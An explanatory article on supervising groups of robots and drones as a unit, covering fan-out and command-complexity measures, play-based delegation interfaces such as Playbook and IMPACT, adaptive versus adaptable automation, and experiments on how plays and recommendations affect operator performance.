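# Commanding a team of robots as one unit: plays, delegation interfaces and swarm control

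## Why supervising robots one at a time reaches a limit

In team command, one person, the operator, gives a single order to a group of robots, and the robots or their software work out what each machine should do. For example, an operator might outline an area on a map and leave ten drones to divide it among themselves and search it. Researchers have worked on such methods since the early 2000s, largely for military drones and for search and rescue. In some systems the operator calls a play, a named plan that software turns into tasks for each robot. In others the operator changes a setting that all the robots share, steers a few robots that influence the rest, or states the goal in plain language.

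Each robot still usually has its own operator. US rules for small civil drones forbid anyone to fly more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver. In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, reported that military drones also had at least one operator per vehicle, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI systems for engineering and operations. One person can look after several robots if each can work for a while without help, and the number depends on how long that is.

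### Neglect tolerance, interaction time and fan-out

A robot that nobody attends to usually gets worse at its job. It comes to the end of its instructions, drifts off course or drives into a dead end. In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, drew this decline as a curve and marked a minimum acceptable level of performance on it. Neglect tolerance (NT) is the time a robot takes to fall to that level once the operator turns away. Interaction time (IT) is the time the operator must then spend on the robot to bring it back to acceptable work. Fan-out (FO) is the number of robots that one operator can keep working at an acceptable level, and the standard estimate of it is

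FO = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a robot runs for 60 seconds on its own and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention. While it runs, the operator can attend to three other robots for 20 seconds each and return just as the first needs help again. One operator can therefore keep 60/20 + 1 = 4 robots busy. A fifth robot lengthens a full round from 80 seconds to 100, so every robot waits for 20 seconds in each round. The team gets no more work done with five robots than with four, because an average of three are running unattended at any moment in both cases (4 × 60/80 = 5 × 60/100 = 3).

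A designer can raise fan-out by making robots more self-reliant or quicker to instruct, but improving one can worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It might run unattended for a long time, but writing the orders might take so long that the operator gains nothing. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect tolerance, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it also takes longer to reach its destination.

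In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood measured how a robot's own ability affects fan-out. Eight people raced to find ten targets in a maze, each with 18 simulated robots available. Robots that stopped at the first obstacle gave an average fan-out of 1.46. Robots that bounced off obstacles and kept trying gave 2.94, and robots that planned a route around the obstacles within sensor range gave 5.11. In a second competition, Olsen and Wood kept the robots and controls the same but cut the density of obstacles from 35% to 22%, and the average for the route-planning robots rose to 9.09.

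A fan-out figure therefore describes a robot, an interface and a task together. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, 2010) reported that practice ranged from two or three people operating a single robot to one person in charge of 12–16. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for drone supervision, notes that researchers still use the measure for drone fleets.

### Why real operators manage fewer robots

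The four-robot schedule keeps the operator busy every second, and it works only if each robot needs help at the moment the operator comes free. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cited several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each robot in the example takes a quarter of the operator's time, so a 70% ceiling allows only two robots. Simulations by Whetten and colleagues also suggested that operators may be more effective with some spare capacity.

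Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time (WT) to the estimate:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A robot may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help or is busy with another robot. In the example, ten seconds of waiting per visit reduces the number of robots one operator can handle from four to three. Interaction time also tends to grow with the size of the group. Olsen and Wood pointed out that the operator has to look over more robots to choose the next one, then recall what it was doing and why.

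Cummings and Mitchell tested how much waiting matters by having 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences. Most of the waiting occurred because the operator had not noticed a problem. This accounted for 63% of waiting in the session with few changes of plan and 72% in the session with many. Including waiting time reduced the predicted number of aircraft per operator by 36% to 67%, depending on the support software. The 36% drop came with the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version recommended schedule changes, and its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The main cause of delay is more informative, because faster controls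 do not help when the operator has not noticed the problem.

Operators also step in too early. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it stopped making progress, which gave much longer times than people allowed in practice. Their users gave a robot new orders before it failed, because they saw a dead end coming or did not trust it to get around a rock. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) includes this habit in its estimate of fan-out by separating the time a robot can run by itself from the time the operator thinks it can. The two most common older models both overestimated fan-out in their study, and the wider the gap between the two times, the further fan-out fell below what the robots would have allowed. In a follow-up, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), the new model was again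 more accurate in a different test setting.

*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports, in contrast, that the largest manageable team always equals or exceeds the fan-out estimate, and that the order in which the operator serves the robots can affect that maximum. This finding rests on mathematics and simulation. In experiments that Sycara (2016) summarised in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, directing operators to start with the quickest repair improved their results, but by less than theory predicted. The lower figures are therefore probably the better guide for a person at a console.

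Robots can now work much longer without human attention. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robots that learn physical tasks, reports 21 seconds of human intervention for 2,472 seconds of robot operation on one task. At that rate, ten robots would take up 8.5% of one person's time, and the fan-out formula would allow one person to supervise more than a hundred. For a harder task, with 42 seconds of intervention for 1,365 seconds of operation, it would allow a little over thirty. These figures are extrapolated from a single robot, and the averages don't account for several robots needing help at once.

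When the plan changes, for example because the search area shifts, every robot needs new orders immediately, however well it was running. At 20 seconds each, one operator would need more than half an hour to redirect 100 robots. Longer neglect tolerance doesn't shorten that time, which depends on how the work of giving orders grows with the number of robots.

### Command complexity

Michael Lewis of the University of Pittsburgh and several colleagues borrowed a notation from computer science that describes how a program's running time grows with the size of its input. They used it for command complexity, which is how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, n. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) sets out three orders of command complexity.

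If the robots work independently and the operator deals with each in turn, the operator's effort is O(n), meaning that twice as many robots take twice as much work. Examples are a search in which every robot has its own area, and weapons release when the operator must authorise each release separately. Fan-out applies to this kind of work because it assumes that the operator attends to the robots in turn. O(n) work is easy to share, since a second operator can take half the robots.

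Drawing a search region on a map is O(1). The operator performs the same action whether 5 robots or 500 will do the searching.

When an operator has to coordinate robots by hand, the effort grows faster than the number of robots, which is written O(>n). *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams* (Sycara and Lewis, 2012) gives the example of two robots pushing a box. When one robot pushes a corner, the box turns, so the operator must have the other robot push the opposite corner to straighten it. By then the first robot needs attention again. With more robots, more combinations can go wrong. Four robots form six pairs, and ten form 45. Earlier experiments had led Sycara and Lewis to expect this kind of control to be extremely difficult even for small groups.

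The order depends on the command as much as on the machines. Sycara and Lewis illustrated all three orders with drones on the same map display. Marking an area to search is O(1), setting waypoints for each drone is O(n), and adjusting the waypoints so that the drones attack at the same time is O(>n).

O(1) effort is constant but not necessarily small. If a team order takes ten minutes to compose and an individual order takes 20 seconds, the team order saves time only with more than 30 robots. Kolling and colleagues also count a command as O(1) only if the robots handle their interactions themselves, for example by avoiding collisions and not searching the same spot twice. This is a large assumption, and if the robots cannot do it, the operator has to coordinate them, as in the box-pushing example.

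Splitting the group also takes effort. An operator who wants some robots at a bridge and the rest along a road must give two orders. Five groups need five orders, and if every robot is its own group, the effort is O(n) again. Kolling and colleagues put the realistic effort of commanding separate sub-groups between O(1) and O(n), or possibly higher.

Watching the robots is separate work from commanding them, and it can grow with the team even when a single order directs every robot. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in flocks of 4 to 24. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. When a flock had eight more drones than the one before, people answered less accurately than when the size had stayed the same. Hunt and colleagues also cite earlier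 evidence that larger swarms raise workload even in fairly simple monitoring. They acknowledge that software could often flag a missing drone, so their test is better evidence about human attention than about work in a real control room.

Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, extended the fan-out estimate to orders that address a group. Operators needed such orders to handle large numbers of robots, but the larger team left them less able to observe and direct any one robot. That loss matters most when a single robot gets stuck or breaks down and needs individual attention. With a hundred robots in the field, such exceptions can bring back the limit on how many one operator can supervise.

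### Teams and swarms

How robots coordinate with each other determines what an operator can order them to do. Kolling and colleagues reserve the word "swarm" for robots that coordinate through local rules, each reacting to its surroundings and its neighbours. In flocking, the standard example, each robot avoids collisions, matches the speed and direction of the robots near it, and stays close to the middle of them. The flock forms without any robot having a plan for it. A single member of a swarm could probably achieve little alone.

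Other multi-robot systems have explicit goals. Their robots plan for the group and for themselves, and can differ in ability and take different roles. For example, one might search while another relays its radio messages. Below, "team" means this kind of group when contrasted with "swarm".

A play suits a team because it consists of roles and tasks that software can assign. A swarm has no such roles, so the operator instead influences the local rules its members follow. The operator can change a parameter, such as the distance neighbours keep from each other, or steer a leader, a member whose movements affect the others through the same rules.

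Sycara and Lewis observed that role-based teams need a great deal of communication, which makes them prohibitively slow when the number of robots is large. Swarms avoid that bottleneck, but their designers fix the behaviour in advance, so an operator has few ways to change it during a mission.

The name a project gives its system is a poor guide to the system's design. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) described a "swarming ecosystem" of more than 250 air and ground robots, built for a DARPA programme on swarm tactics, but added that "multi-robot system" would be more accurate. Operators command the robots through tactics, an approach that drew on earlier playbook systems.

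## How a play turns one order into tasks for many robots

In American football, the quarterback names a play and the team carries out a manoeuvre it has already learned. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) applied this idea to combat drones with a system called Playbook, described in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*. DARPA wanted one person to control five or more drones, at a time when a single drone over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five people.

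### The task model

An order such as "attack the airfield" works only if the person giving it and the software receiving it share a definition of the attack. Playbook stores such definitions in a task model, a hierarchy that breaks each job the vehicles can do into smaller jobs. In Miller and colleagues' example, a ground attack always consists of flying in, attacking the target and flying out. The operator may add a task that suppresses air defences, and the model then lists artillery, a decoy or an auxiliary attack as ways of doing it. Some tasks have a fixed order. The aircraft must take off first, and if they assemble, they do so before flying to the objective. Tasks also have parameters, which are blanks for details such as a location or a start time.

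For the operator, the breakdown of a play stops at the smallest task a person could or would want to command, such as moving a vehicle to a position. The software usually has to go further, down to tasks such as setting the flaps. A usable plan leaves choices at that level open until the flight. Miller and colleagues imagine a plan that instead specifies a flap angle of 3.17 degrees at a precise fraction of a second, which would be out of date long before take-off.

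The operator also cannot control details below the lowest level at which they can give commands. If a designer makes "move to position" the smallest task, the operator cannot tell one aircraft to slow down.

### From the call to the flight

The 2002 prototype offered three missions, including "airfield denial". An operator who chose it had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, mostly by clicking on a map. The operator could then specify further details, such as which aircraft to use or whether they should fly in formation, or press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to the planner. A workable plan for several aircraft could take as few as five selections.

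The planner works down the task model, picking a method for each open task and splitting the task into subtasks, until it reaches tasks that the next piece of software can carry out. Computer scientists call this hierarchical task network planning. The planner checks the plan against limits on fuel, time and aircraft as it goes. An early choice can rule out later ones, so the menus can grey out options that no longer fit. The planner must keep everything the operator specified. If it can't build a workable plan that does so, for example because the target is too far away for the fuel on board, it must report the problem instead of changing the order.

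The operator can review the finished plan and take back choices. A separate program then passes the plan to the aircraft's control software and makes small adjustments during the flight. Larger changes are harder. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, wrote that a planner for live missions would have to keep checking whether the plan could still succeed despite equipment failures, headwinds or enemy action. It would also have to account for what the vehicles were already doing, so that it did not order an airborne drone to take off. But *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* cites an experiment by Cummings and colleagues in which rapid replanning could overload the operator and make the whole system perform worse.

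The US Air Force Research Laboratory later led development of IMPACT, a prototype control station that uses plays. In *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) reported that it could be used to manage a dozen simulated vehicles on base defence tasks. In *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, Frost, Ruff and Behymer (2022) describe what happens when the operator calls for air surveillance of a building. One program recommends a vehicle based on factors such as travel time and fuel. Another plots a route around no-fly zones, and a third tracks progress and alerts the operator if the vehicle will be late.

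### Watching a building with three drones

A long watch needs several drones, so the planner has more to work out. Suppose an operator has four drones and a play called "watch building". Each drone can fly for 120 minutes and has to land with 15 minutes of battery left. The building is a warehouse 15 minutes away, so each drone can spend 120 − 15 − 15 − 15 = 75 minutes over it.

The operator calls the play, clicks on the warehouse and enters three hours. By default the play keeps one drone over the building at a time, so the planner divides 180 minutes by the 75 that each drone can stay there, gets 2.4 and assigns three drones. The first takes off immediately and arrives at minute 15. The second takes off at minute 75 and relieves it at minute 90. The third takes off at minute 150, takes over at minute 165 and stays until the watch ends at minute 195. The operator has made three inputs without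 choosing a drone, a route or a take-off time.

The same play can take a more detailed order. For example, the operator might ask for thermal cameras, keep drone 2 at base and forbid flight over a school on the direct route.

| Setting | Default | Short call | Detailed call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | None; operator must supply it | Warehouse | Warehouse |
| Length of watch | None; operator must supply it | 180 minutes | 180 minutes |
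| Drones overhead at once | One | One (default) | One (default) |
| Camera | Daylight | Daylight (default) | Thermal (operator's choice) |
| Battery reserve | 15 minutes | 15 minutes (default) | 15 minutes (default) |
| Drones used | Planner chooses | 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 3 and 4, because the operator held back drone 2 |
| Route | Planner chooses | Direct, 15 minutes | Around the school, 20 minutes |
| Take-off times | Planner chooses | Minutes 0, 75 and 150 | Minutes 0, 65 and 130 |

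The detour cuts each drone's time over the warehouse to 65 minutes, so three drones can cover 195 minutes. That is 15 more than the order requires, compared with 45 more under the short call. If the detour added ten minutes each way instead of five, three drones could cover only 165 minutes, and the planner would have to report that it could not meet the order. The operator could then shorten the watch, release drone 2 or allow a more direct route.

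Plans also change in flight. Suppose that after the short call the second drone has a weak battery and must leave after 40 minutes. The planner can launch the third drone at minute 115 instead of 150 to cover the remaining 65 minutes, without any action from the operator. But if the second drone can stay for only 20 minutes, 85 minutes remain, and the third drone can cover only 75. The planner now needs the fourth drone, and someone must have decided beforehand whether it can use that drone without the operator's approval.

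Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, breaks a play called "overfly target" into steps such as getting an aircraft airborne, flying it to the target and photographing the target. The operator can order the whole play or give more detailed commands, either by ordering the steps separately or by entering a series of waypoints. If the operator enters waypoints for each of several aircraft, the effort again grows in proportion to the number of aircraft, or O(n), which the play was supposed to prevent.

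### Five ways of delegating

"Watch the warehouse" and "do not fly over the school" are different kinds of instruction, and they leave the software with different duties. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* distinguishes five ways of delegating. Applied to the warehouse, they might look like this:

1. A goal is a state of affairs to bring about, such as having a record of everyone who leaves the warehouse before noon. The software may use any available means and must report if it can't succeed.
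2. A full or partial plan is a series of actions, such as sending three drones to circle the warehouse in turn. The software follows the plan if it can, whatever the outcome.
3. A negative constraint rules something out, such as flying over the school. The software must report if it can't avoid it.
4. A positive constraint, or stipulation, is something that the plan has to include, such as thermal cameras. Again, the software must report if it can't comply.
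5. A policy sets priorities. For example, watching the warehouse might matter more than the routine patrol of the fence when both need the same drone. The software then tries to get the most value by that standard.

The difference between a goal and a plan matters when something goes wrong. If fog hides the warehouse, drones that follow the plan keep circling even though their cameras show nothing. Software given the goal would have to look for another way to achieve it, perhaps by parking a ground robot at the door. But it might pick a way the operator would never have approved, so an order that states only a goal may need more constraints.

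Policies suit situations that nobody can foresee in detail. Miller describes a system for sharing out communications capacity on a battlefield, in which a commander gives each kind of request a value in advance. A request for weather information might get 0.2, but 0.8 if it is part of a reconnaissance task and is for data from a particular satellite for a particular division. The rules are typically ordered from most specific to most general, and the first one that matches a request sets its value. Higher-ranking commanders can have their own rules. In one example, a request starts at 0.9, drops to 0.5 because the next superior's value takes precedence, and ends at 0.6 after averaging with the 0.7 assigned at the top.

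No single system offered all five methods. The Playbook prototypes handled plans and stipulations, and separate software handled policy. Miller expected that adding negative constraints would take only a modest change to Playbook. Supporting goals would require changing the task model, because it listed actions but did not state the results they were meant to achieve. All of this was still at the proof-of-concept stage, and rigorous tests with operators had yet to show any improvement in performance.

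### Who sets the level of automation

In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller measures how much an operator delegates by the detail in the order, the software's authority to act, and the equipment it may use. With full authority, the software carries out a task without reporting back. With less, it may have to report what it did, give the operator a chance to override it, or wait for approval. With less still, it can only recommend a plan or comment on the operator's own.

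The software's authority can vary within a play. It might choose the route freely but need approval before releasing a weapon, or use a company's own drone without asking but need permission to take one that belongs to the battalion. Such a rule would settle in advance whether the planner may launch the fourth drone in the warehouse example. *Designing by Degree* reports that experts who assessed three designs for an uncrewed naval vessel supported one that used different levels of automation at different stages of a decision. They judged that it matched operational, regulatory and technical realities better than delegating only tasks or only goals.

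The operator sets these levels in adaptable automation, while in adaptive automation the system changes them itself, using criteria its designers chose in advance. *Adaptive automation*, a paper on automated driving, gives the example of a system that returns some control to a person who has stopped paying attention, or takes some over from a person with too much to do. An adaptive drone system might start approving route changes itself when the operator falls behind.

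One argument for adaptive automation is that people are poor monitors. According to *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, studies had shown that performance declines quickly when a person only watches for failures in a fully automated task. Adaptive systems were meant to address this by occasionally giving the person small manual tasks. They also spare operators from having to decide what to hand over when they are busiest. *Teaming with Technology* found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload across studies, with moderate gains in performance and safety. But when the switching was opaque or badly timed, it could erode trust, narrow the operator's attention and make skills harder to keep.

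In *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) argued that adaptable automation could give operators a better grasp of the situation, a more even workload and more reason to accept the system. Miller and colleagues had earlier attributed most of these benefits to operators staying involved in making, reviewing and monitoring the plan. Miller and Parasuraman based their argument on an analysis of the problems with other kinds of automation and a comparison with how people delegate to each other. The argument is plausible, but it does not measure how much operators gain.

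Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent. But letting them choose the level of transparency made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did. This is only indirect evidence about delegation, because choosing what to see is different from choosing what to hand over. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* reports that pilots who tried an interface with four control modes, from manual control to plays, asked for the freedom to combine several modes within a single task.

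For a group of robots, adaptable automation seems the safer starting point, because an unexpected switch could change who is deciding for many vehicles at once, and the operator would have to work out which ones. A system can also combine the two approaches, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses the term "flexible autonomy" to cover both. For example, an operator could agree before a mission that the software may replace a failing drone if nobody answers its request within 30 seconds. The software would then change the level of automation, but only under a condition the operator had accepted.

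Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013), in *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, set a high standard for such interfaces, which should give an operator all the flexibility that a human supervisor has in instructing, redirecting and overriding trained subordinates. They were designing for machines that could not use language as well as people do, an obstacle that language models have since reduced.

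### Where plays break

If a suspect comes out of the warehouse and drives away, "watch building" has no step for following the car. If the playbook includes a "follow vehicle" play, the operator can call it for one drone. Otherwise, the operator has to steer a drone by hand while the rest of the watch continues, or misuse an existing play, perhaps by calling "watch building" on one house after another along the road. The 2002 prototype had only three top-level plays, and its users could not yet add their own. A larger playbook covers more situations but gives the operator more to learn and more to search through under pressure.

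A play can also exclude a method that would work. In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller (2014) gives the example of the "Hail Mary", a long pass to players who have run far down the field. Running with the ball might gain as much ground, but it would not be a Hail Mary. A quarterback who can't get the pass away may run anyway, because the whole team wants to gain ground. Software that has only the definition of the play lacks that broader goal to guide it when the play fails.

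Some bad plans pass every check. "Watch building" keeps one drone overhead unless the operator changes the setting. A single circling drone can't see all four walls at once, so someone may leave by the back door while the camera is on the front. The operator gets no warning, because the plan is feasible and the drones arrive on time. The planner in the 2002 prototype could also make a choice that the operator had not considered, since it selected the best way to complete a plan based on resource use. That rule is sensible for saving fuel but may be a poor one when the mission needs a second camera.

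Showing the operator everything would not solve this. *Delegation and transparency* (Miller, 2014) argues that automation usually can't save people mental effort if they have to follow everything it does and why. *Trust and Delegation* suggests using the order itself to decide what to report. A supervising anaesthetist, for example, reviews the initial plan, hears periodic updates and accepts interruptions when something departs significantly from the plan. Similar reports would alert the operator to the weak battery but not to the unwatched back door, which isn't a departure from the plan.

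An operator who compares plans before approving one has a better chance of noticing a problem. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of experiments, describes an experiment in which participants received two proposals for which vehicle to send and could compare their travel time, search time and fuel use. In the warehouse, though, those figures would not reveal the problem. The display would have to show how much of the building was out of view, and a designer would have to think of that beforehand.

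The operator may also misunderstand what a play includes. Every order relies on unstated shared assumptions, which Miller calls a "backplane" in *Trust and Delegation*. Football captains, for example, don't have to tell their players not to shoot the other team. Machines have far fewer of these assumptions, such as that they should return to a set point when they lose the control signal or issue an alert when fuel runs low.

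Suppose a jammer near the warehouse cuts the radio link. The operator may assume that "watch" includes filming without a signal and bringing the pictures back later, but the task model doesn't include this, so the drone flies home, as its designers intended. The relief drone does the same when it arrives. Miller recommends that software warn the operator before starting a play that would bring fuel down to the alert level, and a similar warning could cover a lost link. But spelling out every assumption would turn the order into a program, and writing it would take up the time the play was supposed to save.

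## What experiments on play-calling interfaces found

Researchers have tested plays mostly in simulated missions, comparing people who could call plays with people who had to steer robots by hand. The results favour interfaces that offer both methods, but are less clear about larger teams and cases where the software's plan is wrong.

### Capture the flag with up to eight robots

In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) reported three experiments with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag in which each side tries to take the other's flag while protecting its own. Participants supervised up to eight robots against the same number of opponents, using plays, waypoints set by hand, or both. The plays came from a simple version of Playbook, and Miller, one of Playbook's designers, was among the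 researchers.

In the first experiment, participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. The delegation interface raised their success rate and shortened the missions. An unpredictable opponent is a good test of team orders because a player may suddenly have to redirect every robot.

In the second experiment, participants did best when they could use plays and waypoints as they saw fit, though they reported a slightly higher workload. Some of the extra work may have come from deciding which method to use. Having both still seems worthwhile, because participants need waypoints to correct a single robot's path, and plays save them from directing every robot separately.

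The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how broad an order could be, from detailed instructions to general ones, and in whether a player could assign a play to several robots at once or only to one. Flexible interfaces gave better results than restricted ones with four robots, but not with eight.

That result is disappointing for team command, which should help most when there are many robots. But the experiment compared flexible interfaces with restricted ones, so it does not show that plays stop working at eight robots. The opponent's team also grew from four to eight, which may have made the game harder in ways unrelated to giving orders. If the loss is real, it may be because choosing how to delegate takes attention, and operators have less to spare when they command a larger team. A designer could then give busy operators fewer choices, such as a short list of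 plays with sensible defaults.

Parasuraman and colleagues also built a computer model that represented the operator's work as a network of small tasks, and ran it many times with random variation. The simulated changes in workload between interfaces closely matched the experimental data, though the reported match was only for workload, not success in the game. A designer could use such a model to estimate the workload of a new interface before building it.

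Freedy, Weltman and colleagues were cautious about these findings in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (2007), although Parasuraman was a co-author. They wrote that the RoboFlag work had partially validated delegation on a relatively simple task, and that it still needed testing in realistic military scenarios. They planned a scenario in which an operator would use two ground robots and a helicopter to make a convoy's route safe. The researchers would introduce an obstacle in the road, a loss of communication and a mechanical failure, and success at capturing a flag is a poor guide to how well an operator would handle such problems.

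Freedy and colleagues also named two possible drawbacks of delegation: a higher or more uneven workload, and slow switching between tasks. Results from a simulated capture-the-flag game support the second concern. People supervising four or eight robots acted more slowly when they switched tasks than when they repeated one. Switching took longer at a high level of automation than at a low one, possibly in part because people who have handed over more of the work know less about what the robots are doing when they return to them. An operator who often changes tasks may therefore lose some of the time that automation saves. The number of robots did not affect the delay from switching.

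### Plays compared with manual control and camera tools

An experiment by NASA, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and Israeli researchers shows in more detail where plays help. In *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018) had six pairs of participants share three or five simulated drones during eight-minute missions. One partner watched a building entrance in a city, and the other watched a suburban road. Their most important task was to attack armed vehicles, after confirming each target with a second drone's camera. They also had to track military vehicles, mark civilian vehicles and answer chat messages.

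Each pair worked in three ways:

- **Manual control:** Participants set each drone's flight path and aimed its camera separately.
- **Camera tools:** Participants had three aids. One showed where every camera was pointing and which drones would have a clear view of a given place. Another kept a camera covering the same area of ground as the drone moved. The third linked cameras so that they looked at the same point.
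- **Plays:** Participants could call three plays. "Surveillance" sent drones to circle and watch chosen points, and "Route Recon" sent them along a road. "Prosecute Target" locked the cameras on a target and put the laser and missile on standby, but the participant still had to activate the laser and fire. Participants could choose the drones or let the software choose.

| Measure | Manual control | Camera tools | Plays |
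|---|---|---|---|
| Armed vehicles attacked correctly | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to attack an armed vehicle in the city | 65 seconds | 32 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Civilian vehicles marked correctly | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Time to answer a chat message | 28 seconds | 32 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Overall score, as a share of the maximum | 62% | 48% | 66% |

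In Fern and colleagues' experiment, plays ranked first overall, but their lead over manual control was not statistically significant. Both methods scored significantly higher than the camera tools. The clearest advantage of plays over both alternatives was in marking civilian vehicles. Participants tracked about 59% of military vehicles, with no significant difference between the three methods.

The overall score did not include speed, and Fern and colleagues argued that including it would have increased the advantage of plays. But in the city, plays and the camera tools each cut the time to attack a vehicle by about half. Fern and colleagues attributed both gains to a feature that helped participants point the second camera at the target. The gains therefore seem to have come from sharing the target's location between drones, which a designer could provide without plays. On the suburban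 road, where targets were easier to find, the three methods did not differ significantly in speed.

Fern and colleagues also suggested that plays had freed some of the participants' attention, since people marked more civilian vehicles and replied to messages faster. However, participants replied to fewer messages with plays than under manual control, which suggests the opposite, although the difference averaged less than one message per mission. Fern and colleagues thought that people might have focused too narrowly on the cameras or might have needed more practice. Participants' workload ratings averaged about half of the scale under all three methods, so they did not settle the question.

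The average overall score rose from 55% with three drones to 62% with five, without a significant rise in reported workload. Fern and colleagues concluded that the pairs could probably have handled more. But two people shared the five drones, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about one person commanding dozens.

The sample also limits what the results can support. All 12 participants were men aged 19 to 25 who played video games for at least ten hours a week, and none had flown a drone or served in the military. The partners already knew each other and shared drones during the mission, so one person's result could depend on the other's, and the experiment in effect compared six teams. Trained crews might have benefited more from the camera tools, which Fern and colleagues thought took longer to learn than the plays.

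Fern and colleagues also cited three studies from 2009 to 2011 in which Playbook improved performance and workload compared with manual control or with automation for single drones. Members of the RoboFlag group took part in two of them. The 2018 experiment, run by a largely different group, only partly supports the earlier work, because plays improved some tasks but did not clearly improve the mission as a whole.

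### Plays that do not fit and recommendations that are wrong

The three plays in the NASA experiment closely matched the participants' tasks. Fern and colleagues warned that the benefit depended on this match, and that a small set of plays would be less useful where tasks change often. They wrote that operators in those conditions need to be able to modify the plays easily.

Researchers working on Playbook call a situation a "non-optimal play environment" when no play produces the behaviour the operator needs, or when the available plays fit poorly. They worry that people who are used to good plays may trust a poor one too readily, or may lose the practice they need to take over by hand.

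Work on other kinds of automation suggests both concerns are reasonable. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) describes an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which software helped people diagnose faults while they handled other tasks. The software improved their performance at both, but about half of the participants followed it when its diagnosis was wrong. Those who had used the most automated version also did worse when they returned to manual work. Manzey and colleagues recommended a medium level of automation where people need to keep their manual skills. For a play interface, that might mean having operators practise flying individual vehicles even when the plays are working well.

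An operator can also receive a play that fits the mission but contains a bad choice, such as the wrong vehicle. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues on a similar choice, though not with drones. Participants had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and choose a friendly unit to engage it. One version of the software listed possible pairings with facts such as the distance between units, without recommending one. Three other versions made recommendations: one ranked all the pairings, one gave the top three, and one gave only the top pairing. The recommendations were correct either 80% or 60% of the time.

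Correct recommendations made participants more accurate and faster. Accuracy rose most when the software named a single best choice. Incorrect recommendations sharply reduced accuracy in all three versions that gave them, but the version that only listed facts caused no such drop. The harm was greater when the software was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo attribute this to people checking reliable software less carefully because its mistakes are rare.

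An invented example shows how such software can improve the average result while making some decisions much worse. Suppose an operator chooses well 75% of the time without help, 95% of the time after a correct recommendation and 30% of the time after an incorrect one. If the software is right 80% of the time, the operator chooses well in 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30% = 82% of cases, which is better than working alone. But in the 20% of cases where the software is wrong, it lowers the operator's chance of choosing well from 75% to 30%. If the software were right only 60% of the time and the operator trusted it just as much, the average would fall to 69%, worse than with no help.

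Average performance is a poor guide when rare mistakes are serious. In a simulation with four highly autonomous drones, the most automated version, which acted unless the operator stopped it, gave the best results on several measures, but its drones also destroyed friendly targets more often.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo concluded that software can safely do most of the work of collecting and analysing information, but that people should keep a larger part in risky decisions unless the software's advice is completely reliable. But people without recommendations also make poor choices when they are short of time. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain in which participants under time pressure had to redirect one of several missiles to a new target, and often picked one that was adequate but not the best available. In another study that Chen and colleagues review,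 pilots under airline-style time pressure decided faster but less accurately because they did not use all the information they had.

A display could give reasons with its recommendation, which might help operators accept good advice and notice bad advice. In Rovira and colleagues' experiment, participants given a list of facts could still see the underlying information, and they did not lose accuracy when the software was wrong. But that version made no recommendation, so the result does not show that reasons would protect people who also receive one. More encouragingly, Tatasciore and colleagues found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent.

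Reasons also take effort to read. In an experiment that varied both the transparency of a display and the method of transferring control, more transparent displays made people worse at monitoring the system and increased their workload, which the researchers had expected to fall. An operator may have time to study the reasons when making a single decision but not when several plays are under way.

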